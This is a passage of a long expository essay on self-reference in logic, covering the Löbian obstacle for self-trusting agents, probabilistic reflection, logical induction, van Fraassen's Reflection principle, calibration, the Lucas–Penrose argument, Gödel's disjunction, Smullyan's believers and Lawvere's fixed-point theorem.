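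One could also build a program to trust its successors without proof. Demski and Garrabrant warn that such programs tend to be consistent but unsound, and may put a task off forever. Suppose a program has to press a button on some day, and each day's version waits if it believes a later version will press it. Every version believes this, so none presses the button. No single day refutes the belief that a later version will press it, so the belief never produces a contradiction. PA with the added axiom ¬Con(PA) is consistent but unsound in the same way.

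*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the obstacle affects not only proof but also the logics of knowledge and belief used in most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy. With "knows" or "believes" in place of "proves", these logics satisfy the three conditions from which Löb's theorem follows once the language allows self-reference. They also prove that nobody knows or believes a contradiction, and by Löb's theorem any logic that proves this is inconsistent.

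### A sentence about its own probability

In 2013, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász tried replacing certainty with probabilities. They considered a reasoner that assigns a probability P(A) to every sentence A of a language, including sentences about those probabilities. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence L, a *probabilistic liar*, that is true exactly if P(L) is less than ½.

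Suppose that the reasoner knows its own probabilities exactly, so that whenever P(A) = x, it is certain that P(A) = x.

- If P(L) is less than ½, the reasoner is certain of this, and therefore certain of L. Then P(L) = 1.
- If P(L) is ½ or more, the reasoner is certain of this too, and therefore certain that L is false. Then P(L) = 0.

Both cases are contradictory, so no reasoner with consistent beliefs can have exact knowledge of this kind. Christiano and his co-authors replaced it with a weaker principle, for all fractions a and b:

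> If a < P(A) < b, then the reasoner is certain that a < P(A) < b.

The reasoner can now know its probabilities to within a millionth, or any other margin, but not exactly. P(L) still cannot be 0.3, because the reasoner would be certain that P(L) was between 0.2 and 0.4, and so certain of L. But P(L) can be ½. The reasoner is then certain that P(L) is between 0.49 and 0.51, and between 0.4999 and 0.5001, but considers it equally likely that P(L) is just below ½ and that it is not below ½. The values just below ½ differ from it by less than any ordinary fraction, and the language cannot rule them out, just as PA cannot rule out the extra elements in its non-standard models.

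*Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* outlines the proof that such a reasoner is possible. For any assignment of probabilities, take the set of assignments that give probability 1 to every true statement of the form a < P(A) < b about the original assignment. A fixed-point theorem by Shizuo Kakutani implies that some assignment belongs to its own set, so it gives probability 1 to every true statement of this form about itself. The public forecast that allowed for its own effects existed for a similar reason, but here infinitely many numbers must be right at once.

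In *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had run the workshop behind this work, called the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. That is generous, because the result gives the reasoner a consistent way to be unsure about L, which is less than a definition of truth. P(L) is exactly ½, not less than ½, so L is false. An outside observer can work this out, but the reasoner still gives L a probability of ½.

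The weaker principle also has an odd consequence. Let G be a sentence that is true exactly if P(G) is less than 1. If P(G) were less than 1, the principle would make the reasoner certain of that, and so certain of G, which is a contradiction. So P(G) = 1, and the reasoner is certain of G but also certain that P(G) is less than 1. We cannot remove this oddity by requiring that when the reasoner is certain of a sentence, it is also certain that it is certain. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) proves that this requirement contradicts a few very basic rules for probability. The reasoner also cannot be certain that it satisfies the weaker principle for all sentences, since that would lead to a contradiction.

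The philosopher Catrin Campbell-Moore takes a different approach in *How to express self-referential probability*, where some self-referring sentences have only a range of probabilities. For some of these, one can assert only that the probability is at least 0 and at most 1.

### Why no program can calculate these probabilities

Kakutani's theorem shows that a suitable assignment of probabilities exists, but not how to find it. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, prove that no program can calculate probabilities for all the sentences of arithmetic if the probabilities add up properly and every theorem of PA has probability 1, so a cleverer proof would not supply a program either.

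Suppose a program could compute such probabilities. It could then go through the sentences one by one, adding either the sentence or its negation to a collection, and always choosing so that the probability that everything collected so far is true stays above zero. This would produce a complete and consistent theory that contains PA and that a program can list. By the first incompleteness theorem, no such theory exists.

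At best, we can hope for a probability that is *computable in the limit*, meaning that a program produces a series of guesses that approach the right value. We can never tell how close the latest guess is, or whether it is too high or too low. Such probabilities need not be useless to finite beings, because we can also require the guesses along the way to be sensible. Mercier and colleagues consider such probabilities useless, and they would be right if the guesses could be arbitrary.

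### Beliefs as prices

For someone who has not calculated the 87,653rd digit of π, ten per cent seems a reasonable probability that it is a 7. Standard probability theory instead requires a probability of 0 or 1, because logic and the definition of π already determine the digit. Proof-based programs do not give the ten per cent answer either. *Math for AI safety* (2026) observes that one kind distinguishes only between what it has proved within its time limit and everything else.

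*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices. Each day the reasoner sets a price for a share in each sentence, and a share pays $1 if the sentence is true. Meanwhile, a slow program proves theorems from a chosen set of axioms, such as those of PA. A *trader* is a program that decides each day what to buy and sell at the current prices. The number of steps it takes to decide can grow no faster than a fixed power of the number of days so far. A trader *exploits* the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay limited. A *logical inductor* is a computable sequence of prices that no trader exploits.

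This requirement forces every price to settle eventually, because if the price of some sentence swung between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could keep buying at 40 and selling at 60. Now suppose a fast program produces a series of theorems with very long proofs. If their prices stayed well below $1, a trader could buy shares in all of them and profit when the proofs arrived. A logical inductor must therefore learn to expect such theorems long before it can prove them. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved results after checking enough of the earlier ones.

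Garrabrant and colleagues construct a logical inductor using the fact that for any trader there are prices at which it makes no trades. Their algorithm combines more and more traders into a single one and sets each day's prices so that this combined trader makes no trades.

Such prices exist only because traders must change their orders gradually as prices change. The sentence "today's price of this sentence is below 50 cents" shows why. A trader that could react abruptly would buy a share whenever the price was below 50 cents and sell one otherwise. It would make at least 50 cents a day from any computable market, so logical inductors would be impossible. A trader that must react gradually cannot switch from buying to selling all at once at 50 cents. There is one such sentence for each day, and their prices approach 50 cents.

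A logical inductor based on PA also assigns a probability to Con(PA), the statement that PA is consistent. For any computable function f, the probability it assigns on day n to "a search for a contradiction in PA will succeed within f(n) steps" falls towards zero as n grows. But the probability of Con(PA) does not approach 1, because PA does not prove Con(PA), and the probability of any sentence that PA does not prove converges to a value below 1.

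Mercier and colleagues show that we cannot require the price of every general statement to approach $1 as the evidence for it accumulates. If the probability of "every number has property F" always equals the limit of the probability that the first n numbers all have it, then every true sentence of arithmetic has probability 1 and every false one has probability 0. By Tarski's theorem, arithmetic cannot define such probabilities, so no program could approximate them.

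### Deferring to one's later opinions

In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a rule for trusting one's future opinions, which he called *Reflection*:

> P_now(A, given that P_later(A) = r) = r.

If you learned that tomorrow you would give rain a probability of 80 per cent, you should give it 80 per cent now. This follows from probability theory if you are certain that you will learn only truths and revise your beliefs by the standard rules. Suppose a detective thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that a fingerprint will match Miss Scarlet's. If it matches, the detective will be 90 per cent sure that she is guilty, and if not, 10 per cent sure. The detective's probability today that she is guilty must be 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3, which is the average of the two possible later probabilities, weighted by how likely each is.

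The rule fails for people who expect their thinking to go wrong. In 1991 David Christensen imagined a drug that makes people certain they can fly. If you learn that you will be certain of this in an hour, you should suspect the drug rather than start believing now that you can fly. William Talbott pointed out in the same year that ordinary forgetting also makes the rule fail. You are sure that you ate spaghetti last night, but in a year you will have only a rough estimate based on how often you eat it, and that is no reason to be less sure today.

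Van Fraassen argued that a bookmaker could arrange a series of bets that would guarantee a loss for anyone who broke the rule. Christensen replied that a bookmaker can do the same to a married couple who disagree, by betting with each spouse separately, even if both are rational. Disagreeing with your future self may be no more irrational. Van Fraassen also compared stating an opinion to making a promise, which you undermine if you add that you may well not keep it. But a person can sincerely hold an opinion now and expect a drug to change it.

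The probabilistic liar is a counterexample that involves neither drugs nor forgetting. Let L now be true exactly if the reasoner's *later* probability for L is below ½. If the reasoner learned that this later probability would be above ½, it should conclude that L is false and give it a probability near 0 today. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that even a good reasoner should break the rule here, because learning its exact later probability gives it information that it will not have used in forming that probability.

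Their *self-trust theorem* avoids the problem by making the information less exact. For a threshold p and a small margin δ, let w be a weight that is 0 if the later price of a sentence A is at most p, 1 if it is at least p + δ, and in proportion in between. If E is the reasoner's estimate today, and A counts as 1 if true and 0 if false, then, apart from an error that shrinks to zero over time,

> E(A × w) ≥ p × E(w).

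Roughly, if the reasoner learned that its later price for the sentence would be clearly above 70 cents, it would now give the sentence a probability of at least 70 per cent. For the liar sentence with p = ½, the later price is so close to ½ that w is almost 0, so the exception has little effect.

The self-trust theorem is stronger than a guarantee that a reasoner expects its opinions to be right on average. Suppose a reasoner gives a sentence a probability of 50 per cent, but expects to become certain that the sentence is false if it is true, and true if it is false. The reasoner's expected later probability is also 50 per cent, although it expects to be completely wrong. The theorem rules this out in the long run.

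A logical inductor's probabilities may take a very long time to become reliable. Someone could choose the prices for the first billion days at random, and the whole series would still count as a logical inductor, because no trader can make unlimited gains in a finite time. Garrabrant and colleagues admit in their 2016 paper that their algorithm is "ultimately impractical".

### Recent extensions

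Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, obtains a guarantee that holds at every moment by giving the reasoner a *reflective oracle*, a hypothetical component that ordinary computers lack. The oracle answers questions about whether a program's probability of outputting a 1 is above a given threshold, even if that program consults the same oracle. When the probability is exactly at the threshold, the oracle may answer at random, which prevents contradictions like the one in the liar paradox. A predictor with such an oracle can include itself among the hypotheses it considers. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses a fixed-point argument to show that a related oracle exists for predictors that have to model themselves.

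Kusum's predictor can predict almost as well as rules that cover only part of what happens. Suppose that every second digit of a sequence repeats the one before it, and the other digits follow no computable pattern. Ordinary Solomonoff induction, the theory of ideal prediction that AIXI uses, can fail to learn the repetition. With a reflective oracle, the predictor's total disadvantage against such a rule is at most the length in bits of the rule's shortest description, plus a constant. No ordinary program can replace the oracle, but one can approximate it in the limit.

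People who work on self-improving AI have also returned to the Löbian obstacle. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes probabilistic reflection as only a partial solution, and aims only for approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. A forum post, *what comes with cheap math*, models both human intellectual progress and improvements in AI using logical induction, to ask when people can justifiably trust AI.

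### Expecting to be right

A reasoner has better grounds for trusting itself if its record is good. Forecasters are *calibrated* if it rains on about 30 per cent of the days when they forecast a 30 per cent chance of rain, and likewise for other percentages. In 1982 the statistician Philip Dawid proved that forecasters with coherent probabilities, who learn each outcome before making the next forecast, must be certain that they will be calibrated in the long run. The expected error of each forecast is zero according to their own probabilities, so the errors should cancel out over time.

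A forecaster can have this certainty without any skill. Suppose a forecaster is certain from the start that each toss of a coin has a 90 per cent chance of landing heads, whatever happened on earlier tosses. After a million tosses, half of them heads, the forecaster still forecasts 90 per cent and is still certain of being calibrated in the long run. Most people would abandon the assumption much sooner, but following their own probabilities never leads the forecaster to do so. Dawid concluded that his theorem counted against the view that coherence is enough.

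In 1985 another statistician, David Oakes, proved that no forecaster of this kind is calibrated on every possible sequence of outcomes. For example, if it rains exactly when the forecast chance of rain is below 50 per cent, the forecasts below 50 per cent are always too low and the others are always too high. Oakes's result is compatible with Dawid's theorem, because forecasters give a total probability of zero to the sequences on which they would fail.

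The rainy days in this example follow the same rule as the daily liar sentences. A logical inductor is also badly calibrated on those sentences if we sort its prices into two groups, those below 50 cents and those at 50 cents or more. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a form of calibration that uses gradual boundaries, as the self-trust theorem does, so prices just above and just below 50 cents are treated almost the same.

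### What remains on trust

A logical inductor has more reason to trust itself than the forecaster with the coin. If it kept making an error that some trader could detect, the trader would profit until the prices changed. The method can therefore reveal its own faults, unlike Roxanne's way of checking her fuel gauge. But the order in which the algorithm considers traders and the weight it gives them affect which errors it corrects first. These choices act much like a prior, and the theorems do not show that any of them is right for the questions we care about.

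A logical inductor also assumes its axioms without proof. Suppose someone bases one on PA plus the false axiom ¬Con(PA). This system is consistent, so the theorem about self-trust still applies. The reasoner becomes ever more confident that PA contains a contradiction, and it trusts its later opinions as much as any other logical inductor does. It also learns to expect that no search with a computable time limit will find the contradiction. No trader can exploit this combination of beliefs, because no finite search will disprove the false one.

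## How far does the analogy with Gödel hold for minds and observers?

A logical inductor takes its theorems from a formal system, so Gödel's theorems apply to that system directly. They also apply to people, scientific communities or physical devices only if these have the features the proofs rely on.

### What the theorems need

In their usual form, Gödel's theorems are about a system with

- a fixed set of axioms;
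- conclusions that a program could list one by one;
- closure under logic, so that whatever follows from its conclusions is also one of its conclusions;
- consistency;
- enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs.

In *Gödel's Theorem: An Incomplete Guide to Its Use and Abuse* (2005), the logician Torkel Franzén collected arguments that ignore these conditions. Some used Gödel to argue that the Bible cannot contain all the answers, that the framers of the United States Constitution chose incompleteness over inconsistency, and that Ayn Rand's philosophy must be incomplete or inconsistent. None of these is a formal system, because no mechanical rules determine what follows from them, so Franzén thought such comparisons could be analogies at best. He also stressed that where the theorem applies, the gaps it guarantees are in arithmetic. A theory of stars could leave some statement about whole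 numbers undecided and still answer every question about stars.

The table checks each condition.

| Condition | A human mind | A scientific community | A physical device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed axioms | No, people change their minds | No, scientists replace theories and sometimes standards of proof | Yes for a computer running one theorem-proving program, no for a thermometer |
| Conclusions a program could list | Yes for one lifetime, unknown for an idealised mind that never dies | Yes for any finite period, otherwise unknown | Yes for an ordinary computer with no outside input |
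| Closure under logic | No, people overlook consequences | No, though one person may find what another missed | Only with a suitable program and unlimited time and memory |
| Consistency | Probably not | No, published results contradict each other | Depends on the program |
| Describing its own proofs | Yes for written proofs, only partly for what happens in the brain | Yes for published proofs | Yes for a suitably programmed computer, no for a thermometer |

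A person makes only finitely many statements in a lifetime, so a program can list them all. But no finite set of statements contains all its own logical consequences, because even one statement has infinitely many. Gödel's theorems therefore apply at most to an idealised mind with unlimited time.

A mind that fails one of the theorem's conditions is usually no better off for it. Someone who overlooks consequences of their beliefs knows less than an ideal reasoner with the same beliefs. Powers that no program has would not by themselves make a mind both sound and complete. As we saw with set theory plus every truth of arithmetic, a reasoner that can describe its own conclusions is either unsound or incomplete, even if no program can list those conclusions.

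### The Lucas–Penrose argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argues that Gödel's theorem proves that minds are not machines.

1. A machine works by definite rules from definite starting information, so the statements it can produce as true are the theorems of some formal system.
2. If that system is consistent and contains arithmetic, it has a Gödel sentence, which the machine cannot produce.
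3. A person who follows Gödel's argument can see that this sentence is true.
4. The machine is therefore not an adequate model of the person's mind.

As we saw with PA, adding the missing sentence as an axiom does not help the machine, even if it keeps adding new ones forever. Turing had objected that a person who outwits one machine has won only a "petty triumph", since another machine could supply the answer. Lucas replies that he needs to beat only one machine at a time, because anyone who thinks the mind is a machine has to specify which machine it is. He claims he can then find something that machine cannot do.

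Lucas also discusses a machine that works more like a scientific community, suggested by Carl Hempel and Hartley Rogers. It adopts unproved statements, such as Goldbach's conjecture, as provisional axioms and drops them if they lead to a contradiction. Suppose such a machine starts from PA and considers every sentence of arithmetic in turn, keeping each one unless it contradicts PA or the sentences kept before it. The machine may need to revise its choices many times, and no program can list the sentences it eventually settles on. This set of sentences can be both complete and consistent, which would be impossible for a formal system containing PA. But the sentences cannot all be true, because the set is definable in arithmetic and, by Tarski's theorem, the set of true sentences is not. Lucas noticed the danger that the machine might adopt the negation of a Gödel sentence, which would never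 lead to a contradiction.

The weakest step in Lucas's argument is the third. Gödel showed that the Gödel sentence is true *if* the system is consistent, and PA can prove this conditional about its own Gödel sentence. To do better than the machine, a person would have to know that the machine is consistent. Lucas admits that "there is no absolute proof of this". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this objection goes back to Hilary Putnam in 1960, and there is wide agreement that arguments like Lucas's fail. Artemov instead objects that a machine can verify its own consistency with a selector proof, but inconsistent theories have such proofs too.

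The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in 1989 and again in 1994. McCullough points out that Penrose needs two assumptions about the statements that mathematicians consider "unassailably true". They must all be true, and this fact must itself be unassailable. Now consider the following sentence:

> This sentence is not an unassailable belief of Roger Penrose.

If all of Penrose's unassailable beliefs are true, then this sentence is also true, because unassailably believing it would make it false. So if Penrose is unassailably convinced that all these beliefs are true, he must accept the sentence, which makes one of his unassailable beliefs false. This reasoning doesn't depend on whether his brain works like a computer. McCullough concludes that Penrose's argument, if it worked, would rule out *any* mathematical theory of the mind. The more modest conclusion is that we cannot both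 fully describe our own reasoning and be certain that it is sound.

McCullough also imagines probes that read a person's beliefs and flash a "yes" or "no" light to match. An experimenter asks, "Will the 'no' light flash?" If the person has no opinion, the "no" light stays off and the correct answer is no, but the person cannot come to believe this without making the light flash. More thought or greater intelligence would not help.

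Penrose's 1994 book also contains a subtler argument. Suppose I am a machine whose conclusions are the theorems of a formal system F. I trust my own reasoning, so I conclude that F is sound, and that F′, which is F plus the statement "I am F", is sound too. The Gödel sentence of F′ is therefore true. But I derived this sentence from the assumption that I am F, so F′ should prove it. No sound system can prove its own Gödel sentence, so I am not F.

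Shapiro, in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose’s new argument*, objects that the argument seems to need a notion of truth that applies to sentences about truth itself, and that its premises are then inconsistent. If so, the contradiction comes from something like the liar paradox and doesn't refute the assumption that I am a machine. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, develops a consistent theory of this kind of truth, called DTK, in which to test the argument. *Analysis of Penrose’s Second Argument Formalised in DTK System* reports that Koellner found two of the argument's steps illegitimate, and defends those steps. *Penrose New Argument and Paradox*, however, shows that no consistent theory can express the argument in a straightforward way, and that a version that succeeds relies on a "pathological feature" of the theory behind it.

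### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel drew a weaker conclusion that is much easier to defend. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, sets it out using K, the set of all mathematical statements that an idealised human mind could prove, and assumes that everything in K is true.

Suppose that some formal system F proves exactly the statements in K. Then F is sound, so by the first incompleteness theorem there is a true sentence that F neither proves nor disproves. Since F and K are the same, no human could ever prove or disprove it either. So at least one of the following holds:

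- no machine can produce exactly the mathematics that an idealised human mind can prove;
- there are mathematical questions that no human could ever settle.

This is *Gödel's disjunction*. In his 1951 lecture Gödel called it a "mathematically established fact". He believed the first alternative and rejected the second, because he thought human reason would be irrational if it asked questions it could not answer. But he recognised that his theorems do not decide between them.

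He also thought either alternative counted against materialism. If the mind surpasses every machine, it cannot be just a brain with finitely many parts. If some truths are beyond us, mathematics cannot be our own creation, because a creator must know everything about what it creates. The second inference is doubtful, because inventing the rules of the Game of Life did not enable Conway to tell which patterns eventually settle down.

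Koellner describes EAT, a formal theory with axioms for arithmetic, truth and K, in which the disjunction is a theorem. William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson worked out how EAT fits with three claims about the idealised mind.

| Claim | Compatible with EAT? |
|---|---|
| The mind is equivalent to some machine | Yes (Reinhardt) |
| The mind knows that it is equivalent to some machine | Yes (Carlson) |
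| There is a particular machine that the mind knows it is equivalent to | No (Reinhardt) |

The last two claims differ as knowing that some lottery ticket will win differs from knowing which one will. If you knew that you were a particular machine M, and that everything you prove is true, you would also know M's Gödel sentence, which M cannot prove. But you could know that you were *some* machine without knowing which, and so without being able to identify its Gödel sentence. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf suggested in 1967 that we might be machines and be unable to find out which.

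These results concern a highly idealised mind. K contains no mistakes, and it contains every truth of elementary logic, even though most of these truths have more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe. We can therefore learn little from the disjunction about actual mathematicians, who are fallible and may well be machines in the relevant sense.

To show how hard it is to recognise consistency, Koellner used the system consisting of PA and the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. This system is consistent if and only if the hypothesis is true, and in 2018 nobody knew whether it was. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge and the AI model Claude have since proved it, in 17 million lines of computer-checkable code. AI proofs of long-open theorems like this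 one show that machines can settle questions that mathematicians had been unable to, but each proof is a finite derivation in a formal system, so they do not show which half of Gödel's disjunction is true.

### Believers to whom the theorems apply

The logician Raymond Smullyan described idealised believers with the features that the second incompleteness theorem requires. Suppose Ada is one of them. She believes every truth of basic logic, and if she believes P and "if P then Q", she believes Q. Whenever she believes something, she believes that she believes it. She also knows she reasons in these ways. These conditions correspond to D1, D2 and D3, with "believes" in place of "proves".

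In *Forever Undecided* (1987), Smullyan sends such believers to an island where every native is either a knight, who makes only true statements, or a knave, who makes only false ones. A native tells Ada, "You will never believe that I am a knight." Ada accepts the island's rules and believes that her own beliefs are consistent. She reasons as follows.

1. If I ever believe that he is a knight, I will believe that I believe it. But I will also believe what he told me, which is that I never believe it. My beliefs will then be inconsistent.
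2. My beliefs are consistent, so I will never believe that he is a knight.
3. That is what he said, so his statement is true and he is a knight.

Ada now believes that the native is a knight, so by the reasoning in the first step her beliefs are inconsistent. Her mistake was to believe in her own consistency. If she had formed no opinion about it, she could have stayed consistent. In that case he would have been a knight, but she would never have believed it.

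The native's statement acts as a Gödel sentence. A real visitor could avoid the difficulty by doubting that every native is a knight or a knave. This is not an option in arithmetic, because the diagonal lemma supplies the sentence and PA proves the equivalence.

Smullyan calls a believer *modest* if she believes "if I believe P, then P is true" only when she believes P. By Löb's theorem, any believer like Ada is modest, provided she can form enough self-referring beliefs. Ada therefore cannot believe in general that her beliefs are true unless she believes everything. Another of Smullyan's believers wrongly thinks she is inconsistent, much like PA with the added axiom ¬Con(PA).

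These stories show that Gödel's reasoning applies to beliefs as well as to symbols on paper. The stories apply to real people only to the extent that people follow fixed rules and draw every conclusion the rules allow. Ordinary people avoid Ada's contradiction mostly because they stop drawing conclusions before they reach it.

### The knower paradox

Knowledge causes more trouble than belief. In 1960 David Kaplan and Richard Montague presented the *knower paradox*, a version of which the medieval philosopher Thomas Bradwardine had already discussed. It concerns the sentence

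> N: Nobody knows that N is true.

N is the sentence "Nobody knows that N is true." Suppose somebody knows that N is true. Whatever anyone knows is true, so N is true, which means nobody knows it. This contradicts the supposition, so nobody knows that N is true. But that is what N states, so we have proved N. If proving something is a way of coming to know it, we now know that N is true, which contradicts what we proved.

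Gödel's sentence leads to a limit on what PA can prove, whereas N leads to a contradiction. This is because PA cannot prove "if PA proves P, then P" for every P, but we readily accept "if somebody knows P, then P" for every P. To avoid the contradiction, some philosophers deny that every proof gives us knowledge. Others distinguish levels of knowledge, so that no sentence can be about knowledge at its own level.

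EAT avoids the paradox by restricting its language. One can attach "it is humanly provable that" to a sentence, but cannot treat human provability as a property of code numbers, so the diagonal lemma cannot be used to construct a sentence like N. Koellner notes that without this restriction, theories of this kind generally become inconsistent. So Carlson's result, that a mind could know that it is a machine, is about a mind whose language cannot express the paradox, although people can express it easily.

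### One theorem behind many diagonal arguments

In several of the arguments so far, something refers to itself and reverses the result. Lawvere's 1969 paper *Diagonal Arguments and Cartesian Closed Categories* presents the famous arguments of Georg Cantor, Russell, Gödel and Tarski as special cases of a single fixed-point theorem. *From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler* (2010) gives a simple version of the theorem for sets.

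Imagine a table with one row and one column for each item in some collection, and an answer in every cell. A *pattern* is any way of assigning an answer to each column. *Lawvere's fixed-point theorem* then states:

> If every pattern occurs as a row, then every operation on the answers leaves at least one answer unchanged.

To prove it, we choose an operation and apply it to each answer on the diagonal. This gives a pattern, so it occurs as a row, which we call row r. Let a be the answer where row r crosses the diagonal. We made row r by applying the operation to the diagonal, so applying the operation to a gives a again.

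The theorem is often more useful in its contrapositive form. Swapping "yes" and "no" changes both answers, so some pattern of answers does not appear as a row in a table of yes-or-no answers.

Cantor proved that the whole numbers can't be paired one to one with all the sets of whole numbers. If row n of a table shows which numbers belong to the set paired with n, some pattern is always missing from the table, so some set has no partner. By the same argument, any collection has more subsets than members.

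**Turing.** If a program could fill in the earlier table of programs and inputs, the flipped diagonal would be one of the table's rows. Where that row crosses the diagonal, the entry would have to stay the same after swapping "halts" and "runs forever". The swap changes both, so no program can fill in the table.

In Gödel's proof, the rows are formulas with one variable, and the columns are their codes. Each cell contains the sentence we get by putting the column's code into the row's formula. The operation turns a sentence A into ¬□A, which expresses that PA does not prove A. Arithmetic can express both substitution and provability, so applying the operation to the diagonal gives another row. The operation therefore leaves some sentence G unchanged, in the sense that PA proves G ↔ ¬□G.

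In the last two cases, the proof needs only one particular pattern to be a row. This gives Turing a contradiction and Gödel the sentence he wanted. Higuchi (2025), in *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem*, stresses that each application also needs its own assumptions and work. For example, to get from Gödel's sentence to incompleteness, we must also know that PA is consistent and that it can verify its own proofs. *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* concludes that there are really no paradoxes here, because each one only shows what would go wrong if a system exceeded its limits.

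### Do Wolpert's and Breuer's theorems have this form?

Wolpert's theorem that no device can infer its own answer barely fits the analogy with Gödel. If a device could do so, it would have a setup in which "yes" and "no" were the same answer, so the proof relies on the fact that swapping them changes both. The proof needs no code for the device, and in each possible history it needs only a table with a single cell for the device's answer. This explains why Wolpert's devices need no capacity for self-reference.

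Breuer's theorem does not fit the diagonal pattern. Its proof only compares two states of the world that look the same from inside. No operation reverses an answer, and the observer does not need to describe itself. *Substructural fixed-point theorems and the diagonal argument* (Roberts, 2021) shows that some diagonal arguments fall outside Lawvere's original version, but a broader version would not cover Breuer's proof either, because the proof has no diagonal step. The closest diagonal result about self-measurement concerns property D, "an observer in this state answers 'no' when it examines itself". In that argument's table, the rows are the observer's states as examiner and the columns are its states as the thing examined.

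### Sharing a proof and following from a theorem

Two theorems can have similar proofs without either following from the other. Wolpert's theorem holds in a universe with four possible histories, where we can check every fact by hand. Gödel's theorems do not apply to such a small list of facts, so Wolpert's theorem cannot follow from them. Cantor's diagonal argument does not depend on Gödel's theorems either, since Cantor published it 40 years earlier.

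Some limits in physics do follow from Gödel's work. For example, the second incompleteness theorem is part of why ZF cannot prove that one of Cubitt and colleagues' materials is gapless. Svozil adds that such limits arise only in systems that can support self-reference, substitution and universal computation.

Lawvere disliked grand conclusions drawn from Gödel's incompleteness theorem. nLab's *Lawvere's fixed point theorem* quotes his remark that his 1969 paper, *Diagonal Arguments and Cartesian Closed Categories*, had "demystified" the theorem by deriving it from simple algebra. In his 2006 commentary on the paper, Lawvere reports a suspicion among scientists that some of the publicity around Gödel was meant to replace science with belief.

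The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter makes a better case for the analogy than most, partly because he claims less. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), he compares our inability to represent our own minds completely to our inability to see our faces with our own eyes, and he accepts that applications of Gödel's theorem outside mathematics are metaphors. Rickles, in *The ‘No-Jootsing Theorem’ and the Nature of Consciousness*, quotes his later account of "jootsing", or jumping out of the system, by noticing the rules one has been following and stepping outside them. Hofstadter claims that no computer or brain can formalise this process as a whole. Unlike Lucas, he expects that computers will also be able to joots.

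In mathematics, stepping outside a system is more than a metaphor. A mathematician who trusts Peano arithmetic (PA) can step outside it by adding Con(PA), the statement that PA is consistent. Turing and Feferman found that no program can correctly describe all the later stages of this process. Hofstadter also applies the idea to art, but nobody has specified the system that the artist is supposed to leave. Rickles goes further and argues that no knower can survey a whole that includes the knower, but this claim is closer to Breuer's theorem than to Gödel's.

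Svozil's best evidence is a letter from Gödel to the computer scientist Arthur Burks, which gives the "true reason" for undecidable sentences as the fact that a language cannot define truth for its own sentences. Svozil suggests that limits on describing oneself from within may therefore underlie the incompleteness theorems. If an observer's beliefs include arithmetic and it reasons in one fixed language of the usual kind, it cannot express the claim that all its beliefs are true, let alone certify it. But an observer does not need a word for truth to record the positions of its own particles, so Gödel's explanation does not account for the limits on self-measurement.
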